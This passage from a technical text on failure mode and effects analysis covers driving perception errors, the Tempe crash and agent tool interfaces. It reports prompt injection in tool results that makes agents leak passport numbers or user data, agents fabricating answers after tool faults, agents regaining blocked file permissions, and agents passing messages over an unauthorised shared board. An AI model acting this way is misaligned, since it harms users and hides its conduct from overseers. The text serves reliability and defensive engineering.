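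| Ghost object | A reflection appears as a pedestrian | It brakes hard, and the car behind may hit the vehicle | Sometimes, if the ghost jumps or vanishes |
| Shifted position | A pedestrian in the road appears one metre to the side, on the pavement | It does not brake | No |
| Changed identity | Pedestrian 12 walks behind a van and reappears as pedestrian 31 | It has no record that she was walking towards the road | Sometimes, if one number ends where another begins |
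| Flickering class | The class alternates between cyclist and pedestrian | The forecast of her path keeps changing | Yes, by comparing lists |
| Stale message | The positions are 300 milliseconds old and the planner treats them as current | It brakes too late | Yes, if the time stamp is right |
| Overconfident uncertainty | The stated margin is a quarter of what it should be | It passes too close | Not from a single list |

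The stale message is the easiest to put into numbers. At 50 km/h the vehicle travels 13.9 metres per second, so a delay of 300 milliseconds costs 4.2 metres. Braking at 6 m/s² takes

v² / 2a = 13.9² / 12 ≈ 16 metres,

which means that the vehicle now needs about 20 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out just over 16 metres ahead, a vehicle that brakes at once stops in front of her, and one that brakes 300 milliseconds later hits her at about 25 km/h. At 100 km/h the same delay costs 8.3 metres on top of a braking distance of 64. The delay is then a smaller share of the total, but in the corresponding case the impact speed rises to 36 km/h.

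Delay also shifts perceived positions sideways when the vehicle is turning. At 10 degrees per second, the vehicle turns three degrees in 300 milliseconds, so a person 30 metres ahead appears about 1.6 metres to one side of where she is. This can make her appear to be on the pavement when she is in the road. If the time stamp records when the image was taken, the planner can correct most of this error by calculating how far the vehicle has moved since then. If it records when the message was sent, the planner can't correct for the delay before sending, so the FMEA row needs a separate version for each type of time stamp.

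An overconfident margin is harder to notice because, as with the detector's confidence scores, the failure shows only across many outputs. Suppose the list gives a pedestrian's position with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and the planner adds three standard deviations, or 0.6 metres, to the gap it leaves when passing her. If the errors follow a normal distribution, she should be more than 0.6 metres closer than stated about once in 740 passes. If the true standard deviation is 0.8 metres, this happens about once in four or five.

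### The same error in two planners

Every entry in the effect column depends on the planner as well as the list. Suppose the list arrives ten times a second. One planner brakes as soon as a pedestrian appears in its path, while a second waits until she has appeared on three lists in a row. A ghost that lasts for one list makes the first planner brake hard and has no effect on the second. If the detectors find a real pedestrian only in every other image, the first planner brakes and the second never does. Even when she is on every list, the second planner starts braking 200 milliseconds later, during which the car travels 2.8 metres at 50 km/h. Waiting for three lists therefore resolves the ghost row but worsens the effect in the row for a missing object.

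*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes a way to calculate the entries in the effect column. It tests a planner with hypothetical objects, using that planner's own definition of what action an object would require. One of its planners warns when the time to collision falls to four seconds and brakes at two. At 50 km/h, those times correspond to about 56 and 28 metres from a stationary object. If a pedestrian standing 40 metres ahead is missing from the object list, this planner fails to give a warning. A planner that brakes only when stopping requires a deceleration of 6 m/s² would not have acted at that distance, so the omission has no effect yet.

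The effect of leaving out an object also depends on the other objects present. The warning planner responds to the most urgent object in the vehicle's path, so leaving out a distant pedestrian changes nothing while a nearer car already requires harder braking. The omission starts to affect the planner's response once that car turns out of the path.

*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) tested two published planners on 1,440 traffic situations, using results from a real two-mode detector. One of the planners, IDM, a standard formula for following the car ahead, responded to the detector's errors in too few situations to compare which errors mattered most to each planner. With a synthetic error profile that contained more misses, both planners responded often enough, and their rankings of the errors agreed fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.81. A supplier's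 FMEA for one planner is therefore a reasonable starting point for another, but a team that copied the effect column would probably get some rows wrong.

The tracing needs a stopping rule, or every upstream error will seem to lead to a crash. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, counts an upstream error as a possible cause of a planning error only if it can alter something the planner uses, such as the existence, position or class of an obstacle. It labels links that hold only in certain scenes, and marks links that need several conditions at once with an AND. Under these rules, a camera error that changes only the colour of a car would stop at the tracker. A camera's failure to detect a pedestrian would affect the planner only if the radar also missed her or the tracker dropped her.

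### Feeding modelled errors to a planner

Engineers can also find the effects by experiment. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) built a model that imitates a particular detector's mistakes and used it to search for those that make a learned planner plan a collision.

EMPERROR takes the true positions of all objects in a scene, together with a map, and produces a list of objects that the detector might have reported. Earlier models mostly disturbed each object separately and could not reproduce duplicate detections at different distances along the same line of sight, or errors that affect a whole row of parked cars. EMPERROR processes all objects together and includes false detections. Hanselmann and colleagues compared the models using their own measure, which adds up the gaps in precision between a model and the real detector at every level of recall (the share of real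 objects found). Depending on the detector, EMPERROR's total was 15% to 32% smaller than that of the best simpler model.

The model generates each error pattern from a set of internal numbers, and it learns a mean and a standard deviation for each number in a given scene. Hanselmann and colleagues started from the means, which give the most likely errors, and adjusted the numbers step by step to bring the planned path closer to another object. They let each number move at most one, two or three standard deviations from its mean. The planner had learned to imitate human drivers, and they trained a separate version of it on each detector's output so that its training data included that detector's usual errors.

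The scenes came from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded 20-second drives. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned path hit something within three seconds.

| Detector | Real detector output | Most likely modelled errors | Worst errors found within one standard deviation | Worst errors found within three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.88% |
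| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 6.28% |

The second and third columns nearly agree, which suggests the model is a fair substitute for the real detectors. The largest rise is 85%, for BEVFormer, measured against the model's own most likely errors. Most of the harm was along the direction of travel, with the planner braking suddenly or accelerating while the traffic was standing still. An engineer filling in the "shifted position" row by hand might well have considered only sideways errors.

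These figures don't belong in an occurrence column, because the search looked for the worst case. The errors it found were no larger than those DETR3D makes, so each is believable on its own, but the search does not show how often they would occur together. The other cars also followed their recorded movements whatever the planner did. Each test ended with the plan and the vehicle never drove the path, so no later list could correct the mistake. Injecting errors while a simulated vehicle drives removes that limit but takes more resources. Finally, the planner received one list at a time without identity numbers, so a changed identity could not affect it, though it could seriously affect a planner that relies on history.

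Later work has gone in two directions. One group of papers simplifies the error model so that mathematics can replace the search. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, from 2025, writes the output of perception as

PEM(W) = W + ε,

where W is the real environment and ε is the error. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) then considers random jumps, measurement noise and a bounded bias, while *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) concentrates on missed detections and noise. Engineers can analyse the whole control loop with such a model. The price is coverage, since neither selection includes a changed identity or a margin that is too small.

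*Injecting Hallucinations* distorts the information that reaches the planner instead of modelling a detector, so it does not depend on a particular sensor, perception system or calibrated error distribution. This is close to an automated interface FMEA. A team could use it before choosing a detector, but would not learn how often each distortion occurs.

Calibrating on the wrong data may be worse than not calibrating at all. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, the synthetic profile came from 46,469 objects in KITTI, an older driving dataset. It predicted a difference of 0.34 in the share of objects found between the detector's two modes. The measured difference was 0.12, so the profile greatly overstated how much the choice of mode mattered for both planners.

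### The Tempe crash

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road when an Uber test vehicle hit her in March 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 account, the radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, so the missing-object row does not apply. The software then classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the class changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to forecast her path and treated her as stationary. When a class lasted long enough for a forecast, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane rather than cross the road.

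The "flickering class" row covers this failure, but only if someone who knows the forecasting software fills in the effect column. To someone who knows only the detector, the row looks harmless, since the object is on the list at roughly the right place and a planner should avoid a bicycle as much as a pedestrian. Someone who knows the receiver would enter "history discarded, object treated as stationary". An analyst could have found this before the crash by asking, for every field in the message, what the receiver does when that field changes from one list to the next. That question is easier to think of in hindsight, and a team with many fields and a deadline might have skipped the class field. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed.

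The analysis would also have needed other rows. The software made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing, a gap in the forecasting function that would belong in a functional table. It also delayed emergency action for one second after identifying a hazard, because the developers worried about false alarms. That delay was a control for ghost objects, and nobody seems to have added the risk it created to the rows for real objects.

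These entries mattered because the vehicle had so little time to brake. Stopping from about 70 km/h at 6 m/s² takes roughly 32 metres, so the vehicle could have stopped in front of the pedestrian if it had braked about 1.6 seconds before the impact. The software recognised the collision at 1.2 seconds. Braking immediately at that rate would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 35 km/h, but the one-second delay used up nearly all of the remaining time. The Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, since she had been looking at her phone. An interface FMEA of the software does not cover the operator.

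### Correct perception and failed action

Investigators could read the Tempe vehicle's object list and see where the error arose. This is harder when one network both describes the scene and chooses the action, as in vision-language models, which take images and text as input. *VLAN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small models of this kind (3 to 11 billion parameters) on navigation tasks for drones, four-legged robots and people with different needs.

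For each route, Hu and colleagues recorded whether the model named the right category of obstacle and whether its planned movements reached the goal without a collision. The first four columns below give their results as shares of all routes. The last two are calculated from them by division.

| Model | Right name, success | Right name, failure | Wrong name, success | Wrong name, failure | Success rate after a right name | Success rate after a wrong name |
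|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4.8% | 23.3% | 8.5% | 63.4% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.3% | 12.8% | 39.7% | 30.1% | 57% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9% | 16.4% | 33.2% | 21.4% | 64% | 61% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 26.5% | 12.3% | 37.6% | 23.6% | 68% | 61% |
| Idefics3-8B | 14.9% | 10.4% | 40.4% | 34.2% | 59% | 54% |
| Molmo2-8B | 4.8% | 9.7% | 24.1% | 61.4% | 33% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 4.5% | 16.7% | 20.1% | 58.7% | 21% | 26% |

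In the main text, Hu and colleagues treat the four groups as outcomes and not as causes, because a model may name a barrier correctly and still misjudge where it is or fail to allow for the kind of robot it is guiding. A table caption in the paper is less precise and calls the second column "pure planning failure", as if the split separated perception errors from planning errors.

The last two columns give another reason for caution. The success rate is at most seven percentage points higher when the model names the obstacle correctly, and for Llama it is lower. If the robot's movements depended on the name, a wrong name should lower the success rate much more. The name is probably closer to a second output than to an input for the action. The category may also matter little on many routes, since a robot can walk around a box that it mistakes for a barrier.

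"Failure" here covers outcomes of very different severity. The smallest model avoided collisions on 95% of the drone's routes and 98% of the four-legged robot's, but succeeded on only 13% and 5% of them, mostly because it didn't reach the goal. An FMEA would need separate rows for stopping short of the goal and hitting someone.

The failures in the first two rows of the object-list table also differ greatly in frequency in such models. In the navigation tests of *Dive into the Scene* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed objects in 46.6% of samples and reported non-existent ones in 2.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model from 2025, missed objects in 23.8% and reported non-existent ones in 4.6%. It gave an object a wrong attribute in 57.8% of samples, compared with 40.1% for Qwen. A team that replaced Qwen with Gemini would have fewer missing objects to deal with but more wrong descriptions.

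### Networks without an object list

An end-to-end driving network turns camera images into a path. Some of these networks still have internal stages that correspond roughly to detection and planning, but the stages pass each other a long series of numbers whose meaning emerged in training. Nobody can write down the unit or reference frame of any one of these numbers, or say what would count as a ghost object in it. EMPERROR does not cover these numbers because it produces lists of boxes, and Hanselmann and colleagues name extending it to them as future work.

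Developers can train the network to also output an object list, which engineers can inspect to find out what the network can detect. But an analyst who treats the list as the interface needs evidence that the path depends on it, because the VLAN figures show that a model's readable output can be nearly unrelated to its action. Those figures came from general-purpose models, and a driving network trained on both tasks together may behave better. A team could check by altering the internal stage that produces the list and seeing whether the path changes.

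There is also a good argument for end-to-end networks. An object list omits a faint shape that falls below the detector's threshold, whereas in an end-to-end network the same shape might still slow the vehicle. An end-to-end network also has no separate tracker and planner that could measure distance from different points, such as the camera and the bumper. The Tempe error could not occur in the same form, because the network has no rule for deleting an object's history when its class changes. Training may still have produced something equivalent, and engineers have no list of classes to search for it.

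The only interfaces left for an interface FMEA are the network's inputs and outputs. Images still enter the network with a time stamp, an order and a camera calibration, and the path still goes to the brake controller in some unit and reference frame. The row for stale data stays the same, because the vehicle still travels 4.2 metres in the 300 milliseconds after an image is taken. The rows for missing, ghost and shifted objects become failures of the whole vehicle, as in a functional FMEA of such a network, and the team has little to enter under cause except the network itself.

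## Interface failures in language-model agents and their tools

A language-model agent has many more interfaces for analysts to examine than an end-to-end driving network, and people can read most of what passes through them. The agent's language model works towards a user's goal by calling tools, which are ordinary programs such as a flight search or a payment service. The model writes each call as text, the surrounding software runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model as text. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

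### Six interfaces

An interface FMEA can have rows for each of these messages, just as it can for the object list that the tracker sends to the planner. The table describes an agent that also keeps notes between tasks and hands some work to other agents. A parameter is one named value in a tool call, such as a departure date.

| Interface | Failure modes | How they show | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
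| User request to model | Missing or ambiguous detail | The model fills the gap with a plausible value | Ask the user for any required value that the request lacks |
| Tool description to model | Missing or outdated description, wrong data type | The tool rejects calls, or accepts calls that ask for the wrong thing | Generate the description from the tool's code |
| Model to tool call | Wrong tool; missing, invented or wrong parameter; repeated call | An error message if the form is wrong, often nothing if only the value is | Check the form in code and the value against the request |
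| Tool result to model | No result, cut-off result, misread result, planted instruction | An error message after a refusal, a plausible answer after a cut-off result | State in the result how many records exist |
| Memory to model | Outdated, ignored or planted note | The agent repeats work or relies on old facts | Store a date and a source with each note |
| Agent to agent | Omitted condition, lost source | The second agent does the wrong task correctly | Send the original request along with the summary |

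A language model receives the message in five of the six rows. The tool call goes instead to ordinary software, which can reject a date in the wrong format or a parameter it does not have. A model rarely rejects a message and usually interprets even an incomplete list or an unclear instruction as best it can, so many failures in the other five rows produce no error message.

Existing lists of agent errors concentrate on the tool call. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes one such list, ToolScan. Its seven errors are too few calls, repeated calls, invented function names, badly formatted output, and parameters with the wrong name, type or value. A team that relied on this list alone would have no rows in its FMEA for the other five interfaces.

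The memory row is easy to fill in wrongly. Albayaydh and colleagues cite research on web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came after a long history of other interactions. The relevant information was still available to the model, but the agents lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. It would therefore be a mistake to record the failure mode as "lost note" or to list a larger memory as the control.

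Harm can also arise at these interfaces when no component has obviously failed. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. An interface FMEA can include this case if there is a written requirement that every document arrive with its date and status.

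### A travel-booking agent with three tools

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI travel agent with three tools: a flight search, a hotel search and a booking tool that charges a company card. One model plans the trip and passes the plan to a second model, which books it. The severity scores are illustrative.

| Interface | Failure mode | Local effect | End effect | Severity | How it shows | Control |
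|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User request to model | The traveller writes 05/04 for 5 April, and the model reads 4 May | Both searches use the wrong dates | The company pays for a trip in the wrong month | 7 | Only in the dates on the confirmation | Show the date with the month spelled out before booking |
| Tool description to model | The hotel search does not say that prices are per night | The model compares a nightly price with the budget for the whole stay | Three nights cost up to three times the budget | 5 | On the card statement | Put the unit in the name of the field |
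| Model to tool call | The call has no passenger name | The booking tool rejects it | A short delay | 2 | Error message | Check required parameters before the call |
| Model to tool call | The model repeats a booking after a timeout, although the first call went through | The tool makes two bookings | The company pays twice | 6 | Two confirmations | Number each booking so that the tool ignores a repeat |
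| Tool result to model | The flight search returns 10 of 40 flights without saying so | The model treats the cheapest of the ten as the cheapest overall | The company overpays | 3 | Nothing unusual | Return "10 of 40" with the list |
| Tool result to model | A hotel's description tells the model to put the traveller's passport number in the booking note | The model does so | The hotel obtains the number, and the trip goes ahead | 8 | Only in the text of the note | Store passport numbers where the model cannot read them |
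| Memory to model | An old note gives the traveller's previous home city | The search starts from the wrong airport | The traveller cannot use the flight | 6 | In the airport on the confirmation | Confirm old notes before booking |
| Agent to agent | The planning model's summary omits "refundable fares only" | The second model picks a cheaper fixed fare | The company loses the fare if the traveller cancels | 5 | Only if plans change | Send the traveller's own request with the summary |

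The missing name is the easiest failure to notice and the least harmful. For the failure in the last row, Pan and colleagues recommend checking every consequential action against the original authorisation, because permissions can change as agents summarise them for one another.

The table has no occurrence scores because the same agent can complete a request once and fail on an identical one later. In *FAMA*, Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues (2026) ran customer-service agents five times on each simulated airline task. With one common way of prompting, Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, succeeded in 30.4% of single attempts and completed 14.0% of the tasks in all five attempts. If every attempt had the same independent 30.4% chance of success, the agent would complete only about 0.3% of tasks all five times. Success therefore depends heavily on the task and partly on chance, so a team needs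 varied test requests and several runs of each.

### The wrong date, step by step

In the first row of the travel table, a traveller asks for a flight to Lisbon the day before a conference on 05/04, and a hotel for three nights. The model reads the date as 4 May and calls the flight search with a departure date of 3 May, in the format the tool description specifies. The tool finds real flights on that day, the cheapest at €180.

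The model then uses the same date for the hotel search and finds a room for €120 a night. The second model compares the flight with the hotel and finds that the dates agree, since both come from the same misreading. The booking tool charges €540 for a non-refundable trip and returns a confirmation for 3 May. Unless the traveller notices the month, she will have no flight or room in April.

Every tool met its specification. If the model had passed on "05/04" unchanged, the flight search would have rejected the incomplete date, and the model could have asked the traveller what it meant. Instead, the model chose one reading in its first call, and every later message was precise and consistent with the others. The best place for a control is therefore between the traveller and the model, before the first search. A later control would have to compare the booking with the original request and would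 need a rule for ambiguous dates.

### Experiments on wrong parameters

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, measured how faults in an agent's input lead to wrong parameters in its tool calls. They distinguished five kinds of error: a missing parameter, an unnecessary one, an invented parameter name, a parameter in the wrong form, and a value that doesn't match the task, such as the wrong region or date. They collected 600 sequences of tool calls from each of four models and used the correct calls as a reference. They then altered the request, the tool description or the tool result in 15 ways and checked which parameters changed.

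The table gives the share of cases in which a value departed from the task after four of these alterations.

| Alteration | GPT-3.5-Turbo | ToolLLaMA-v2 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parameter deleted from the request | 58.2% | 55.2% | 51.3% | 41.7% |
| Wrong data type in the tool description | 46.0% | 37.8% | 49.0% | 14.2% |
| Corrupted format in the tool result | 19.2% | 3.3% | 13.5% | 5.8% |
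| Field names in the tool result rewritten with underscores | 18.8% | 0.8% | 19.3% | 9.0% |

The last alteration should be harmless, so its effect may be largely ordinary variation between runs. Compared with that row, a corrupted format makes little difference, while deleting a parameter adds 32 to 54 percentage points. The high rate in the first row is unsurprising, because a model cannot know a value that the user never gave. The hazard is that the model often calls the tool anyway. Albayaydh and colleagues cite another study that also found that models invented plausible values for missing parameters instead of asking.

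Invented parameter names appeared in fewer than 4% of cases for every model and alteration. Software can easily catch this error because the tool has no parameter of that name. More than half of the failing cases contained several kinds of error at once, which makes it hard to give each kind its own row and trace its effect separately.

*More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents recover from a wrong tool call. The researchers cut sequences of tool calls off partway, added one wrong call and let the agent continue. For Qwen2.5-72B, leaving the parameters empty reduced the share of completed tasks by 0.2 percentage points, while a wrong value reduced it by 13.0. A call with empty parameters usually produces an error message, but one with a wrong value can return a normal-looking result, which the agents tended to accept.

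The pattern did not hold for all nine models. Wrong values lowered the scores of the six open models by 10.6 to 23.3 points. They lowered those of the three proprietary models by no more than 5.0 points, slightly less than a wrong parameter name did. All the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. The mechanism is more likely to apply to them, since any flight-search tool will return flights for a valid but wrong date.

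Xiong, Wang and colleagues also planted instructions in tool results, as in the passport row. Instructions to leak the user's data worked in 78% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. With GPT-4o, they worked in 86% of cases but reduced task completion by only 2.4 percentage points. Instructions that replaced the user's task worked less often on GPT-4o (26%) but reduced completion by 28.8 points. The two attacks need separate rows because a team that measured only task completion would notice the second but miss nearly all of the leaks.

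### What agents do when a tool fails

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke tools and compared the agents' final answers with the truth. They wrote 30 tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server, and needed two to seven tool calls. Each task had another route to the right answer. They introduced a fault the first time the agent made a call they had selected. Some faults, such as timeouts, cleared on half of the retries, and others never cleared.

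Kaynar and colleagues tested four agents in 2,100 runs under nine kinds of fault. They counted an answer as a fabrication if it asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result. Correct answers ranged from 19% for Llama-3.1-8B to 68% for DeepSeek-V4. The same two agents had the highest and lowest fabrication rates, at 26% and 6% respectively.

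Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly 63% of the time, nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4, but fabricated answers 19% of the time. Fabrications made up about half of its failures, compared with a third or less for each of the other models. Replacing Llama with Haiku would therefore improve the occurrence score in an FMEA but worsen the detection score, because a larger share of the remaining failures would look like successes.

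The kind of fault also mattered. These are the results for five of the nine, averaged over the agents.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result that looks complete | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

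In one case, a tool returned only half of the rows in a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the answer was $48,750. Whether partial results or denied permissions deserve more attention depends on the end effect. Partial results are worse if the main danger is a false answer, but denied permissions are worse if the main danger is getting no answer, since agents almost never found a way around them.

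The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger of a partial result. In 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the tool's output could not be shortened, for example because it was a single row. If all the fabrications came from the other 223 runs, where the data was damaged, the fabrication rate in those runs would be about 56%.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault determines the type of failure more than the agent does, but their calculation supports this only weakly. The fault explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the agent 3.8%, and comparing nine faults with four agents somewhat favours the faults.

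A second, more convincing experiment changed only what the tool returned, keeping the tool, the task and the moment of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs after a misleading partial result, in about 20% after an empty one and in 16% after a plain statement that the data were unavailable. The plain statement helps most when the agent is good enough to act on it. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% after a misleading partial result to zero after a plain statement, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 37% to 33%.

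Agents rarely checked partial or malformed data. In 91% of the runs with such faults, they repeated the tool call at most once. Telling them never to invent values reduced fabrication overall from 17.3% to 13.7% but did not reduce it for partial results, because an agent that does not detect the missing data does not identify its own values as invented. Removing the written reasoning before each action raised fabrication to 25.6%.

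Kaynar and colleagues also tested a control in which a second, stronger model supervised the agent and ordinary code checked the final answer. The code looked for the answer's main figures in the tool results and recalculated sums. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. An early version that asked a model whether the answer was fabricated rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones, which is little better than chance.

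This control was weakest for partial results, where fabrications fell only to 32.1%. The supervising model acted only after an error message, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial results. The code also detected no error, because $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows that arrived. If the tool also reported the full table's row count, it would reveal that rows were missing, unless the fault corrupted the count too. Kaynar and colleagues did not test adding a row count.

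### Which taxonomies are FMEAs

An FMEA needs effects, because severity depends on them. Four recent classifications of agent failures differ in how much of the table they supply.

| Classification | Failure modes | Causes | Effects | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | 65 types | Whether the agent, its surroundings or both were responsible | No | Only as examples |
| MAST, 2025 | 14 modes in multi-agent systems | Partly, through its groups | No | No |
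| Microsoft, 2025 | Security and safety failures, new and existing | In general terms | In general terms | In general terms |
| Pan and colleagues, 2026 | 12 modes | Yes | No | Yes, with detection signals |

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) built the list of failures in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* from 397 cases described in research papers and 1,196 that developers reported on GitHub. Failures of external tools made up 26% of the GitHub records and 3% of those from papers. Li and colleagues warn that these shares reflect what people report, not how often agents fail. Even so, a team that drew its FMEA rows only from research papers would probably have too few rows for tool failures.

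Li and colleagues distinguish failures that originate in the agent from those that originate outside it, which is useful for the cause column of an FMEA. A failed tool call might come from an agent that invents a parameter or from a service that has changed its interface. The largest group of GitHub records was failures to carry out an action during execution, and 61% of these originated outside the agent. In this group, Li and colleagues inspected 50 failures and found visible fixes for 17. Of those 17, developers had fixed all ten external failures outside the agent and four of the seven agent failures inside it. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that an FMEA row for "tool call fails" should name the source of the failure before anyone chooses a control.

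The MAST taxonomy, by Cemri and colleagues, groups 14 failure modes into poor specification, misalignment between agents, and weak verification or stopping. According to Li and colleagues, who also list failure modes, 63% of the GitHub failures they studied have no counterpart in MAST, though MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination than their list does. MAST is a good source of FMEA rows for the interface between agents, but not for the interface with tools.

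Pan and colleagues call their table an AI-FMEA, but it has no column for effects or severity. They define risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, and the table gives neither. The table's columns for detection signals and controls are still useful. For tool failures, the signals are a sudden rise in tool errors and longer sequences of actions. A partial result would cause no rise in errors, so a team should add a signal for it.

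Of the four, Microsoft's taxonomy has the best claim to be called a failure mode and effects analysis. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents it as part of the company's longer effort to catalogue AI failures. In the *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper*, Microsoft's red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, reports that it "conducted a failure mode and effects analysis" of current and expected agents. But an analysis of agents in general can describe effects only in general terms. A cut-off list makes the travel agent overpay for a flight, while in a hospital it might hide a patient's allergy. None of the four can replace a table for a particular system, but all of them can help a team fill one in.

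### Free text has no fixed list of errors

Unlike the driving software's object list, a hotel description can contain any sentence. It might say that the hotel is ten minutes from the venue when that is true only of a different venue with the same name, and a format check would not find the mistake. An analyst also cannot predict the effect from the wording alone, because two models may interpret the same sentence differently.

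Broad types of failure may still be manageable. After finalizing their list of 65 types, Li and colleagues applied it to 12 newer studies, and 68 of the 69 failures fitted an existing type. But a type such as "tool misuse" is too broad for an effect column, since it covers both the missing passenger name and the double booking. Trained annotators also often chose different types for the same failure. Two annotators scored 0.65 for agreement on the GitHub sample, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

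Attackers make a fixed list of failure modes harder to maintain because they have a reason to look for failures that nobody has listed, while accidental failures may repeat familiar types. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revised the company's list after a year of red teaming. According to Feedbagel's news summary, *Microsoft AI Red Team updates agentic AI failure taxonomy*, the revision added seven modes, including goal hijacking and supply chain compromise.

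Analysts can avoid part of the problem by starting from the agent's actions. Only one of the travel agent's three tools spends money, and a booking can be wrong in only a few ways: traveller, date, place, price, conditions, number of bookings, or the note to the hotel. Code can check most of these against the approved plan, whatever text led the model to make the booking. Pan and colleagues recommend an independent gate for such checks that the agent cannot switch off. The gate would stop the second booking after a timeout, but it would let the wrong date through if the approved plan already listed May.

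This approach depends on the actions being few and simple. In the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, one tool accepted only 24 system commands, but one of them was Python, a general-purpose programming language. An agent can use Python to write almost any program its environment allows, so a list of its actions is no shorter than a list of possible messages.

### Channels that are not in the design

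An interface matrix covers only the connections that the designers know about. Agents can create others, because anything that one agent can write and another can read may carry a message. Suppose the travel company runs separate agents for flights and expenses, and the design has no connection between them. If both can edit the traveller's calendar, the flight agent can leave a note there that the expenses agent treats as an instruction. The matrix cell for that pair of agents is empty, so nobody has analysed what such a note could do.

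This has already happened on a large scale. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on a shared board that nobody had authorised.

An agent may also restore access that the design had blocked. In most of their runs, Kaynar and colleagues prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this restriction on 24 tasks with denied files, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 10% to 82%. They rightly counted these as successes, since the agents were allowed to change the permissions. On a company server, the denied permission might be a control, and the same behaviour would then be a failure mode.

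Shared places also undermine the argument that an interface FMEA grows only with the number of connections. A single folder that twenty agents can all read and write opens all 380 possible one-way connections between them. If the team enters the folder in the matrix as its own component, 40 cells are enough instead of 380, because each agent needs one cell for writing to the folder and one for reading from it.

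To find such places, the team can list everything that each agent can write and check who else can read it, including logs, calendars, file names and outside websites. Pan and colleagues recommend blocking network access by default, allowing only approved destinations and watching for traffic that crosses a boundary. Blocking by default is the stronger control because it also covers outside websites that the team forgot to list, but it doesn't protect the shared calendar, which both agents need for their work.

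## Use-related FMEA of people acting on model outputs

A person is often the last safeguard against a wrong output. The Uber test vehicle in Tempe had an operator whose job was to watch the road, and the traveller in the booking example could have noticed the wrong month on her confirmation. A use-related FMEA covers the errors these people can make at each step of use.

The procedure comes from the medical device industry, where companies follow the international standard IEC 62366-1 and guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Their terminology differs, but according to the consultancy Johner Institute, the FDA's "critical tasks" largely correspond to the standard's "hazard-related use scenarios".

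### From tasks to critical tasks

The analysis in FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) begins with a list of everything the user does. For a blood glucose meter, the list has seven tasks: insert the test strip, lance a finger, apply the blood, wait, read the value, interpret it and decide what to do.

Analysts then split each task into perceiving, understanding and acting. A patient might not see the digits in poor light, might see them but not realise that the value is dangerously low, or might realise it and still take the wrong medicine. Larger digits would help only with the first error.

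The FDA defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected, has a result the user did not expect, and does or could cause harm. The definition excludes errors caused solely by a device failure. It also excludes sabotage and reckless use, which a better interface generally cannot prevent.

For every use error, the team records the possible harm and rates its severity. A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could cause serious harm, which includes compromised medical care. FDA suggests that the team include a design engineer, a human-factors specialist and someone who has used the device, such as a patient or a clinician.

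The team then watches people use prototypes, corrects the design, and runs a final validation test of the critical tasks. FDA considers these tests necessary because an FMEA involves no actual users, whose errors often surprise the analysts. Company employees can take part in the early tests, but their familiarity with the device may hide problems.

### Why severity comes before probability

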